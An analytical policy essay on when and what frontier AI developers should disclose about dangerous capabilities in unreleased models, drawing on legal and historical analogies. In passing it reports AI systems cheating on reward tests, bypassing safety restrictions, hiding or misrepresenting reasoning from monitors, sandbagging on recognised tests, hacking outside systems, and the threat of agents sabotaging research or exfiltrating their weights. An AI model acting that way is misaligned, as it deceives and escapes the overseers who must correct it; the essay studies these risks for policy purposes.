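# What AI developers should disclose when they believe dangerous capabilities are near

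## The situation and the terms

A company that trains advanced AI models finds out what they can do before anyone else does. This usually matters little, because the company releases the model some weeks or months later and outsiders can try it. But it matters a great deal if the company comes to believe that a model could help someone commit mass murder, or could escape its operators' control. Two of the largest AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be in roughly that position. In late November, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees doubt their companies can safely release their strongest models, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The public cannot inspect these models, so it depends on what the companies and their staff choose to tell it.

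Mills's sources gave an alarming but thin account of the models. They said both companies have models far more powerful than their released ones, and that recent advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research have made these models difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Part of the problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests. More capable models are better at earning rewards by cheating, which can include bypassing safety restrictions. Monitoring has also become harder. Researchers used to catch bad behaviour by reading the step-by-step reasoning a model wrote out before it acted, but the newest models write down less of their reasoning, and what they write is sometimes misleading.

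Some of this power is already visible. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models were behind the hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. But Mills's account contains no test scores, and its sources are anonymous. Outside evaluators cannot easily provide the missing evidence. *Total research transparency would be nice*, whose author had just run a months-long effort to inform the public about risk at AI companies, complains that evaluators must justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish.

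### Terms

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI is a frontier developer, but a firm that builds a travel app on OpenAI's models is not. A *dangerous capability* is something a model can do that could cause or greatly assist mass harm. The usual example is helping people make biological weapons. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Anthropic and OpenAI warned in 2025 that frontier models were "on the cusp" of helping non-experts do this.

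Developers try to decide how they will respond to a dangerous capability before it appears. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or a law requires further measures. Google calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In 2025 it said that its model Gemini could reach the cybersecurity threshold within the next few months. The developer typically sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

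*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model for its own work, including models it never releases. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's research team, which used the coding system Codex to monitor and debug a training run for Codex itself. Earlier writers mostly counted only systems that nobody outside the company can use. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. Their definition seems more useful here, because under the narrower one a model stops counting on the day of its release, even though it may go on writing its developer's training code.

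*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, describes how it might begin inside a company, with AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) sabotaging further research or copying their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) off the company's hardware.

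Unfortunately the term has no settled meaning. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any loss of the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* asks for more, namely that there be no clear path to regaining control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), it is enough that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research group Apollo Research, reviewed the competing definitions and proposed degrees instead:

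- deviation, which causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain;
- bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain;
- strict loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent, human extinction being the main case.

The Hugging Face hack looks like a deviation on this scale. When a developer says it is worried about "loss of control", listeners need to know which degree it means, because the term alone could refer to anything from an embarrassing incident to human extinction.

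Developers publish most of their information about danger in two kinds of document. A *system card* reports a model's tests and safeguards when the model is released. Developers do not always publish one on time. Transformer noted that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about its safety tests. A model that stays inside the company may never get a card. However, Charnock and colleagues point out that Anthropic disclosed benchmark results and a leap in hacking ability for its model Mythos before releasing it. A *risk report* is a periodic document in which a developer argues how large the catastrophic risk from its models is and why. One example is Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report, for which Anthropic showed METR internal materials and answered METR's questions, an arrangement known as external review.

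### Possible, realizable, imminent

A developer worried about a dangerous capability may hold any of three beliefs, which public discussion tends to conflate. It may think the capability is *possible in principle*, meaning that some AI system could have it some day. It may think the capability is *realizable*, meaning that someone could build it with known methods and available resources, whether or not anyone has. Or it may think the capability is *imminent*, meaning that an unreleased model already has it or that the developer expects it within months or a very few years.

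Larkfield, a hypothetical company, gives its newest unreleased model a ten-step exercise in which the model must escape a sealed test network, copy itself to an outside server, and keep running there. The model completes seven steps. Its predecessor, six months older, completed four.

A cautious researcher at Larkfield concludes only that escape is possible in principle. The model can evidently complete many of the steps, but the test network was much simpler than a real one, and the last three steps may require something nobody has invented yet.

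A colleague read the logs and found that the model failed those steps because it loses track of its place in long tasks. Larkfield has already fixed this fault in other models with a familiar kind of training, and it owns enough chips to do so again. The colleague thinks the capability is realizable, though Larkfield might never choose to build it.

The head of training thinks the capability is imminent because he knows that the relevant training starts in three weeks. The developer is doing this training because customers want a model that can handle long tasks, not because it wants a model that can escape from networks.

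All of them are looking at the same score. They disagree because of what else they know: why the model failed, which methods work, what is on the calendar. An outsider who hears "seven out of ten" has none of this and can't tell which belief the company holds, or ought to hold. The score may also be too low. As the *International AI Safety Report* explains, models increasingly identify tests as tests and then behave differently from how they would in real use. If that happened at Larkfield, the capability might already be present. (For a rival's model, Larkfield would be guessing about nearly all of this.)

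In its Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018, OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building artificial general intelligence, it would stop competing with that rival and start helping it. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." The figure is debatable, but it makes clear what "close" means. A July 2026 statement that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced on his website is less specific. Its signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and it describes the leading companies as believing that they "could be close to automating AI research". That might mean they believe automation is imminent, or only that it is achievable.

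### Duties, laws and promises

When people say that a developer "must" disclose something, they may mean that it has a moral duty, a legal duty or a voluntary commitment to do so. A moral duty applies regardless of what the law requires or the company has promised. For example, METR argues that, insofar as developers impose risks on the public, the public deserves to know what they are doing about those risks. A legal duty comes from a statute or regulation, such as the duty under California's SB 53 to submit quarterly summaries of assessments of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. A voluntary commitment is a promise the company makes, such as the one several developers gave the Biden White House to publish reports for all significant new public releases.

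A company can rewrite its own voluntary commitments, which is a weakness the other two don't have. When OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) quoted Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, who took this as a sign that none of its safety promises are "carved in stone". That seems a little harsh, since a published condition is better than a secret one. But the clause does make OpenAI's promise depend partly on how its least careful competitor behaves.

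A developer can meet one of these three obligations without meeting the others. The White House promise covered only public releases, so a developer that built a dangerous model and kept it internal would not have broken the promise. It would not have broken the law either where no statute covered internal use. It might still have wronged the people it put at risk. A promise can also create a moral duty where there was none before, because other people plan around it.

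### Warnings and disclosures

A *warning* is a statement that the risk is high, while a *disclosure* explains why the developer thinks so, in enough detail for others to check or dispute the reasoning. There were many warnings in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reported that Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI-driven bots could take over the internet in less than a year.

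A warning without evidence gives the audience little to judge except the character of the person who gives it, and the companies' motives are mixed. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain, and pointed to the US midterm elections and their coming stock-market listings. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told her that talk of existential risk draws attention away from current harms, such as military uses of AI. None of this shows that the warnings are false, but the suspicion is reasonable, and companies can't address it by repeating the warnings more loudly.

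*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) came much closer to a disclosure. In it, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal measurements of log-perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the main figures. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki expects more capabilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. This is an odd case for the three beliefs above, because he expects something soon but cannot say what.

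Critics could examine these numbers at once. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the figures but objected that they cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and so miss at least half the picture. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, since they depend on the data and on how each model splits text into pieces. He also reported the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. These objections are serious, but nobody could have raised them against the sentence "the risk is high", because it contains nothing to measure.

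### How the question arose

OpenAI originally aimed to make its findings public and royalty-free, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. By April 2018 it had qualified that aim. Clark (2018), then at OpenAI, attached the company's newly published Charter to his testimony before a US House committee. In the Charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future, and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

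The early worry about openness was mostly that a developer might publish too much. That worry applies best to methods, which others can copy. It applies much less clearly to the fact that a model has a certain ability, and OpenAI's Charter does not promise to tell the public when a model gains one. Its promise to help a rival that gets close depends on OpenAI knowing how close the rival is, which is difficult if everyone has stopped publishing.

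By 2024 there was also concern that developers would disclose too little. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) called on developers to report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. In the same month Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more specific proposal in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor had just vetoed, but they agreed that the public should be told when a developer first observes a novel and major capability, as measured by its own safety plan, even if the model is still in development. The developer would disclose that the capability exists but not how it was achieved. A government institute could make the announcement without naming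 the company. Ball and Kokotajlo feared that companies could otherwise build systems of world-changing capability more or less in secret.

The companies moved partway toward disclosure. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* argued for requirements covering safety frameworks and system cards. Lawmakers in California and Europe then wrote rules that touch on internal use. Charnock and colleagues observed in April 2026, however, that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what information about internal deployments developers should disclose. Seven months later, people outside Anthropic and OpenAI were learning about the companies' strongest models from anonymous staff.

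That leaves four questions. Why would a developer owe the public any information about a model it has not released? When does the duty begin, given that the same test result can support belief in either a distant possibility or an imminent danger? What should the developer disclose, and to whom, if some of the details could help someone do harm? And how precisely must it state its reasons so that others can check its warning?

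## Why the public would be owed disclosure

Most of the people whom a dangerous model could hurt have no dealings with its developer. They don't own its shares or work for it, and many live in countries where it has no office. The main argument for telling them what the developer knows has four premises:

1. The developer imposes a serious risk on people who have not agreed to it.
2. People exposed to such a risk have a claim to know its grounds, meaning the reasons for thinking it serious.
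3. The developer alone holds the relevant knowledge.
4. Disclosure lets people protect themselves or decide politically what to do.

If all four hold, the developer has at least a presumptive duty to disclose. Other considerations might still outweigh it, such as the danger that some details would help an attacker.

### A risk nobody agreed to

Some of the developers' own staff accept the first premise. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" when he left Anthropic in September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said he personally puts the risk of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. He thinks the risk from current models is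 low, but he worries about recursive self-improvement, in which developers hand the work of building new AI systems over to AI.

An unreleased model can still be dangerous, so the case for disclosure can apply before release. When Axios reported staff fears about unreleased models, an Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

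John Oberdiek, a philosopher of law, argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that exposing people to a risk takes something from them even if the harm never comes. Suppose someone hides traps on several paths across a field, and a walker happens to choose a clear one. She is unhurt, but the person who set the traps left her with fewer safe paths than she thought she had. Oberdiek considers this a loss of autonomy. A sign beside the traps would at least let her avoid them. Nobody can avoid an AI system that has escaped human control, so a warning about that risk is useful mainly if people can still influence whether the developer creates it.

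Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, starts from a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk by others. Taken strictly, this right would forbid almost everything. Driving, for example, endangers pedestrians, and any of them could refuse the risk. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) he therefore allows exposure when it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving roughly passes this test, because pedestrians eat food delivered by lorry and most of them drive or take buses themselves.

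Hansson's test doesn't require everyone's consent, which no developer could get. A developer could argue that advanced AI passes the test because it will cure diseases and make everyone richer, and perhaps it will do both. But people can't judge whether accepting the risk is to their advantage without knowing roughly how large it is, and the developer has much of the best evidence. A developer that justifies the risk by AI's shared benefits therefore gives the public a good reason to ask for that evidence.

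Other industries also impose risk on people without asking them, as airlines do when they fly over houses, but they accept scrutiny that AI developers mostly don't. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes how aviation standards require software to be documented throughout its life so that American and European authorities can audit it. The paper contrasts this with Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster, which encouraged what other researchers called "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

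Common practice isn't a complete defence in law either. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat at fault for lacking a working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly went without one. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost.

Aviation is a better precedent for telling an independent authority than for telling everyone, because inspectors read software audits and passengers don't. Nuclear power is closer to the AI case in one respect, because its worst accident could do far more damage than the industry can insure against, and American law caps the industry's liability at that amount. Informing people of a risk matters more when nobody could compensate them for the harm.

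Developers also argue that rivals would impose the risk anyway. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to proceed with development only if certain safeguards were in place. According to Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026), its reason was that developers with weaker protections could set the pace if Anthropic alone stopped. Pachocki has similarly said that OpenAI pursues recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier".

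Even if this is right, it is an argument for building the model, and the developer could do that and still publish its reasons for worry. The public needs the information more if five companies are creating the same danger, because only a rule that binds all five would remove the danger. It is also unclear how far rivals would get on their own. The Center for AI Safety points out that Chinese developers often copy American abilities by distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), so a slowdown in the United States would probably slow them too. The Center campaigns on AI risk, so it is not neutral, but the mechanism is plausible. If the Center is right, the excuse is weakest for the leading company.

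### A claim to the grounds

The second premise borrows an idea about government from Immanuel Kant, who proposed in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the person doing it couldn't openly announce the principle behind it. A developer would have some trouble announcing that it thinks its system may kill people and that it won't explain why.

Kant's test allows some secrets. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999) that some legitimate policies need secrecy, and that citizens should then be able to debate openly what kinds of things officials may conceal. Drivers can approve of unmarked police cars without knowing where the cars are. Likewise, the public could let developers conceal a dangerous method if people knew that such secrets existed and what kind of reason justified them.

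An AI developer's power over the public resembles a state's in one respect, because people cannot opt out of a pandemic or a loss of control the way they can stop buying a soft drink. The public therefore has a claim to disclosure from the developer that it does not have to a soft-drink maker's recipe. But a company, unlike a ministry, has a legitimate interest in protecting its methods, which is a reason to limit the claim to the developer's grounds for believing the risk exists.

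The public may already know that AI has risks, and it would be odd to accuse companies such as Anthropic of keeping quiet about them. Amodei has said that the industry misled people for too long by hiding that its technology has risks, according to Minval Politika's *Глава Anthropic*. Coxon's resignation post had more than 170 million views within days. Anthropic gave 80 of the 261 pages in its IPO prospectus to potential risks from the technology, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

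AI developers have mostly given warnings, with little of the evidence behind them. Because of this gap, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, argues for publishing the evidence itself. Anthropic's prospectus was already circulating among investors when news outlets obtained it. It is also uncomfortable that people deciding whether to buy shares had those 80 pages before the people who would share the danger without owning any stock.

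### What only the developer knows

The third premise is too strong as stated. Outsiders can test released models, and developers let some evaluators see internal material. Developers also don't fully understand what they have built. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who examined OpenAI's published biological-risk tests for its o1-preview model. The analyst could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and didn't know whether OpenAI could tell either.

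The case for disclosure needs only a weaker premise, that the developer, like Larkfield with its test score, has evidence nobody else can get unless the developer shares it. Without that evidence, outsiders can't correct the developer's mistakes. If the developer doesn't understand its own results, that is also worth disclosing, because it affects how much anyone should trust a reassuring judgment.

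### What people could do with it

An individual can do very little with a warning about AI. A bus driver who learns that a private model can help design a pathogen still has to go to work. He can't buy a device that protects him, and he would face the same risk in another town.

Some members of the public have jobs that let them act on a warning. Transformer argues that news of a model's biological abilities must reach biosecurity experts and government officials immediately, so that society can build defences. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that people deserve disclosure closer to when developers notice a capability, so that they have more time to prepare. This argument works best for misuse, since a hospital can stock equipment and a software company can fix a flaw. It's much harder to say how anyone outside the developer should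 prepare for loss of control.

When the danger is loss of control, the public's useful response is mostly political. After Axios published its report on unreleased models, Representative Greg Casar called for Americans to hear directly from the worried employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over loss-of-control risks and quoted the companies' own leaders on the severity of the threat, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*. These responses are evidence that warnings prompt statements and lawsuits, but not yet that they make anyone safer, and President Trump dismissed the September warnings as a hoax.

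Political action also has to come in time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a small cluster to run, and one country can't easily prove to another that it has deleted every copy. If Barnett is right, governments could act on a warning far more easily before training than after it.

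There are good arguments for the developer telling only an elected government, in confidence. A government can compel changes, bring in experts with security clearance and keep dangerous details away from attackers. It may well be the right recipient for some details.

The US government can't be the only recipient of these disclosures. Most people exposed to the risk live outside the United States and can't vote for its government. Americans can, but they can't judge how their representatives respond to a danger they haven't been told about. A government may also prefer not to tell the public. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #172* that the US government had told CAISI, its own centre for testing AI models, to stop publishing evaluations.

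Lawmakers can also receive a poor account. Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked the letter back, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Lawmakers who hear only from the company are unlikely to spot such a problem.

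### Warning one person and informing everyone

The law already requires some people to break confidentiality when they learn of a danger. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, then let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

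In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists have a duty of care to the intended victim when they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. They might meet this duty by warning the victim, calling the police or taking other reasonable steps.

Much of this reasoning applies to AI developers. Under the "should have determined" standard, a developer could not escape the duty by never running the test. The court also held that confidentiality must give way to public peril, and a patient's privacy surely matters more than a company's commercial secrets. The court based the duty on the therapist's relationship with the patient, although the psychologist had not made Poddar dangerous. A developer is more closely connected to the danger, because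 it trained the model and decides whether it runs.

The AI case has no identifiable victim. The same court considered a threat without one in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). The county had released a young offender who had said he would kill some child in the neighbourhood, and within a day he killed one. The court found no duty to warn, because he had threatened nobody in particular and it doubted that general warnings would do much good.

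A developer's lawyers would presumably prefer the second case. But the court was considering a county that releases many offenders, and parents who would soon stop listening to the warnings, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers. Telling the public about a dangerous model would also be meant to let people take part in a common decision, which was never the purpose of a neighbourhood warning.

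*Tarasoff* can't support the whole argument, because the duty in that case is to protect the victim, and warning is one way to do so. A developer that stopped training and secured the weights might satisfy that duty without telling anyone. Under the consent argument, the developer would still have owed people an explanation while it was exposing them to the risk.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

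At least once before, scientists have had to decide whether to tell the public about a risk of human extinction. In the summer of 1942, physicists met at Berkeley to discuss the design of an atomic bomb. Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the planet. Hans Bethe soon found strong reasons to think this couldn't happen. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the bomb project.

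Compton wrote in his 1956 memoir that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him, reported that he had set a limit of about three in a million on the chance of disaster, above which the work would stop. Bethe later denied that the physicists had been weighing a real probability of this kind, so the figure may reflect Compton's memory more than how anyone made the decision.

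The surviving technical account is a Los Alamos report, LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They compared the energy that fusion in heated air would release with the energy the air would lose as radiation. If the losses are larger, the reaction dies out. They found that losses always exceeded gains, but at the most worrying temperatures the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6, before they counted a further effect that made ignition harder still. Such temperatures were far beyond what the bombs of the time could produce. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and satisfactory experiments were lacking. The report is dated August 1946, more than a year after the first nuclear test, and it stayed classified until the 1970s.

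The first three premises fit this case very well. The project exposed everyone on Earth to whatever risk there was, and only a small circle of physicists and officials knew about the question. The fourth premise fits badly, because in 1943 nobody could have told the public about the calculation without telling Germany about the bomb. The warning would have increased another grave danger, and ordinary people could hardly have checked the physics. War seems to me a decent excuse for that silence, provided somebody able to find an error checks the work, and Bethe did at least some of that checking.

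Protecting the bomb's secrecy is a limited excuse. After August 1945 the world knew about the bomb, so keeping it secret was no longer a reason to conceal that physicists had once taken the question seriously. The authorities may still have wanted to protect calculations relevant to a hydrogen bomb, but they could have withheld those and described the question and the answer. The excuse also didn't cover more ordinary dangers. Before the July 1945 test, the army did not warn people living nearby in New Mexico about radioactive fallout, and afterwards it announced that an ammunition store had exploded. With a warning, those people could have stayed indoors or left.

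A closed group that gets one calculation right can still get the next one badly wrong. In 1954, American weapons designers expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

AI developers are in a weaker position than the physicists were, because they have commercial rivals instead of a declared enemy and no calculation comparable to LA-602. Hubinger's 10% is more than 30,000 times Compton's reported limit. Hubinger's figure is a personal guess about a decade of future AI, while Compton's is a remembered limit for a single project. But even if Hubinger's guess is a thousand times too high, the risk would still be above the level at which Compton said he would have stopped.

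### The statements of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics accused the company of imposing this kind of risk. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, led by the Center for AI Safety, says that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI, despite the company's own warnings that people could lose control of such a system and that it could leave power in too few hands. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors while weakening its safety pledges. Early signatories included the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan and Niko Kolodny, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who usually campaigns for faster AI development. The Center for AI Safety says more than 1,000 people have signed.

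The complaint about imposed risk is clearer in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accuses the AI companies of "endangering everyone to enrich themselves" and calls Anthropic the guiltiest. He asks investors whether the return is worth risking the lives of their loved ones. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, says Anthropic should immediately stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and press for binding law that makes competitors stop too. He says "most experts" believe the resulting systems would escape human control, but cites no survey.

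Neither statement is a request for more disclosure, and both rely heavily on what Anthropic has already disclosed. The institute quotes Anthropic's filing with the American securities regulator, in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. A company that had disclosed less would have given its critics less to quote, which is a worrying incentive to stay quiet. This doesn't make the criticism wrong, but some of it may be overdone. Exame reports that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, found the text too strong, and notes that one signatory co-founded xAI, a competitor.

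Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment for *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Mowshowitz recounts that Amodei had answered similar charges in October by listing sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its model Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model until January 2027 to work on safety, according to Jauns.lv's *Bailēs, ka mākslīgais intelekts kļūs nevaldāms, "Anthropic" nolemj piebremzēt tā attīstību*. These are signs of good faith, but they don't resolve the complaint that the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it.

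On 25 November, Amodei replied to an Axios article about criticism from rival executives. He wrote that "we should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or safety (translated from the French in Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d'Anthropic se défend de vouloir "céder le libre arbitre humain"*, 2026). If he applies that principle to his own company, it is hard to see how the public could decide anything without knowing why the company believes there is a risk. He conceded that letting Claude carry out recursive self-improvement alone would not be safe and that limits might be necessary, but he did not say where they should be set.

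## When the duty begins and how soon it must be met

Larkfield, the hypothetical developer whose model completed seven steps of a ten-step escape exercise, could accept that it owes the public a warning and still not know when to give it. Suppose its head of training concludes on 1 March that the next model will be able to escape. The training that supplies the missing skill starts on 22 March. On 15 April the new model completes all ten steps. On 30 April the company's safety committee formally finds that the model has the capability. In June a copy of the model turns up on a server outside the company.

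Larkfield's duty to disclose could start with its belief that dangerous capabilities are near, the day the model crossed the threshold, the committee's finding, or the escape. The event that starts the duty is the *trigger*. The belief came about three months before the escape, and it is the only one of the four events that came before the training that created the danger.

### Four possible triggers

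If a leader's belief triggers the duty, the leader must be someone who can commit the company, such as its chief executive or chief scientist. Outsiders often can't tell who that is. In September 2026 Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That could be Google's considered view or one employee's impression. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) left readers with a similar problem, because it printed the company's warning together with a photo caption giving an estimate of more than 10% that was only Hubinger's.

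The duty can begin before a leader thinks the danger is more likely than not. If Larkfield's head of training thought there was a one in twenty chance of the escape, most people would still want to know about it.

If the duty begins when a developer believes dangerous capabilities are near, outsiders can't tell when it began, and executives can avoid it by not looking into their worries or writing them down. Tying the duty to conduct helps with both problems, because companies seldom give up much to guard against dangers they don't believe in. Anthropic, for example, decided to postpone training its next model. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei said on 30 November that no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks, which he called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that gives up that much time evidently believes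 something about its next model, whatever it has formally decided.

A formal finding is much easier to date. The company's own policy determines who makes it, usually a committee or an executive, and how sure they must be. They may have to conclude that the model has the capability, or only that they can't rule it out, and a model can meet the weaker standard long before the stronger one. But the company also decides when to make a finding, and might avoid making one to avoid the duty. Even a committee acting in good faith can make its finding late if it meets only once a quarter.

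A threshold trigger prevents the company from choosing when its duty begins. Larkfield's duty would begin on 15 April, when the model passed the exercise, even though the committee met two weeks later. This resembles the "should have determined" standard in *Tarasoff*. Someone still has to measure whether the model has reached the threshold, preferably an outside reviewer as well as the company. The trigger works well if the threshold is ten completed steps out of ten, but badly if it is a rate of progress that nobody can measure precisely, or if the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms.

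A duty triggered by an incident requires the least judgment from the developer, and the victim can often establish that the incident happened. It can be harder to establish whose model was responsible. When AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce wrote that it did "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", though the tactics matched earlier activity that it had attributed to the company (quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). But the main problem with waiting for an incident is that disclosure could come too late, because a model that can help design a pathogen may cause a catastrophe without causing any smaller accidents first.

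These triggers fail in different ways, so it makes sense for the duty to begin with whichever comes first. That will usually be a leader's belief, and the others will cover developers who hide their beliefs or never form any. One objection is that developers would have to announce every passing fear, so they need a way to decide which beliefs are serious enough to disclose.

### Why "probable and soon" is too narrow

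A natural rule would be that a developer must speak when harm is probable and soon. Suppose a developer has two worries. One is a 10% chance that a fault in a medical product will kill 100 people next month. The other is a 2% chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic that kills 10 million people in three years' time. Multiplying probability by magnitude gives the expected number of deaths:

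- medical product: 0.10 × 100 = 10 expected deaths
- epidemic: 0.02 × 10,000,000 = 200,000 expected deaths

Neither harm is probable in the ordinary sense. The medical fault is more likely and would come sooner, so a developer following the rule would report it first, if it reported anything. Yet the epidemic's expected death toll is 20,000 times higher. The 2% is surely a rough guess, but even if the true chance were a hundred times lower, the expected toll would still be 2,000 deaths, or 200 times that of the medical fault.

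"Soon" is also a poor guide to when developers must disclose, because the urgency of a warning depends on how long people need to prepare. If hospitals and vaccine makers need three years to get ready for an epidemic, a warning is already urgent when the epidemic is three years away. A company that can withdraw a faulty product in a day needs much less notice.

American securities law has dealt with a similar problem. In 1976 a company called Basic began merger talks with Combustion Engineering. Over the next two years Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating, then announced the merger. Shareholders who had sold their stock after the first denial sued. Basic argued that merger talks don't become important to investors until the two sides agree on price and structure.

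The Supreme Court rejected this bright-line rule in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). It held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on the probability that it will happen and its anticipated magnitude. A merger can be the biggest event in a small company's history, so even tentative talks might matter to its shareholders. To judge the probability, the Court suggested looking at board resolutions, instructions to bankers and negotiations between the two companies. This approach suits AI developers quite well, because board minutes, a sudden increase in security spending or a postponed training run would be evidence of how likely a developer thought the danger was.

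*Basic* offers a way to tell which beliefs are serious, but it doesn't create a duty to disclose them. The Court was deciding which facts are important enough that a company mustn't mislead investors about them, and it said that silence isn't misleading unless the company has a duty to speak. That duty has to come from somewhere else, such as the consent argument. *Basic* also measures magnitude by what matters to investors, so a pandemic would count because it might ruin the company.

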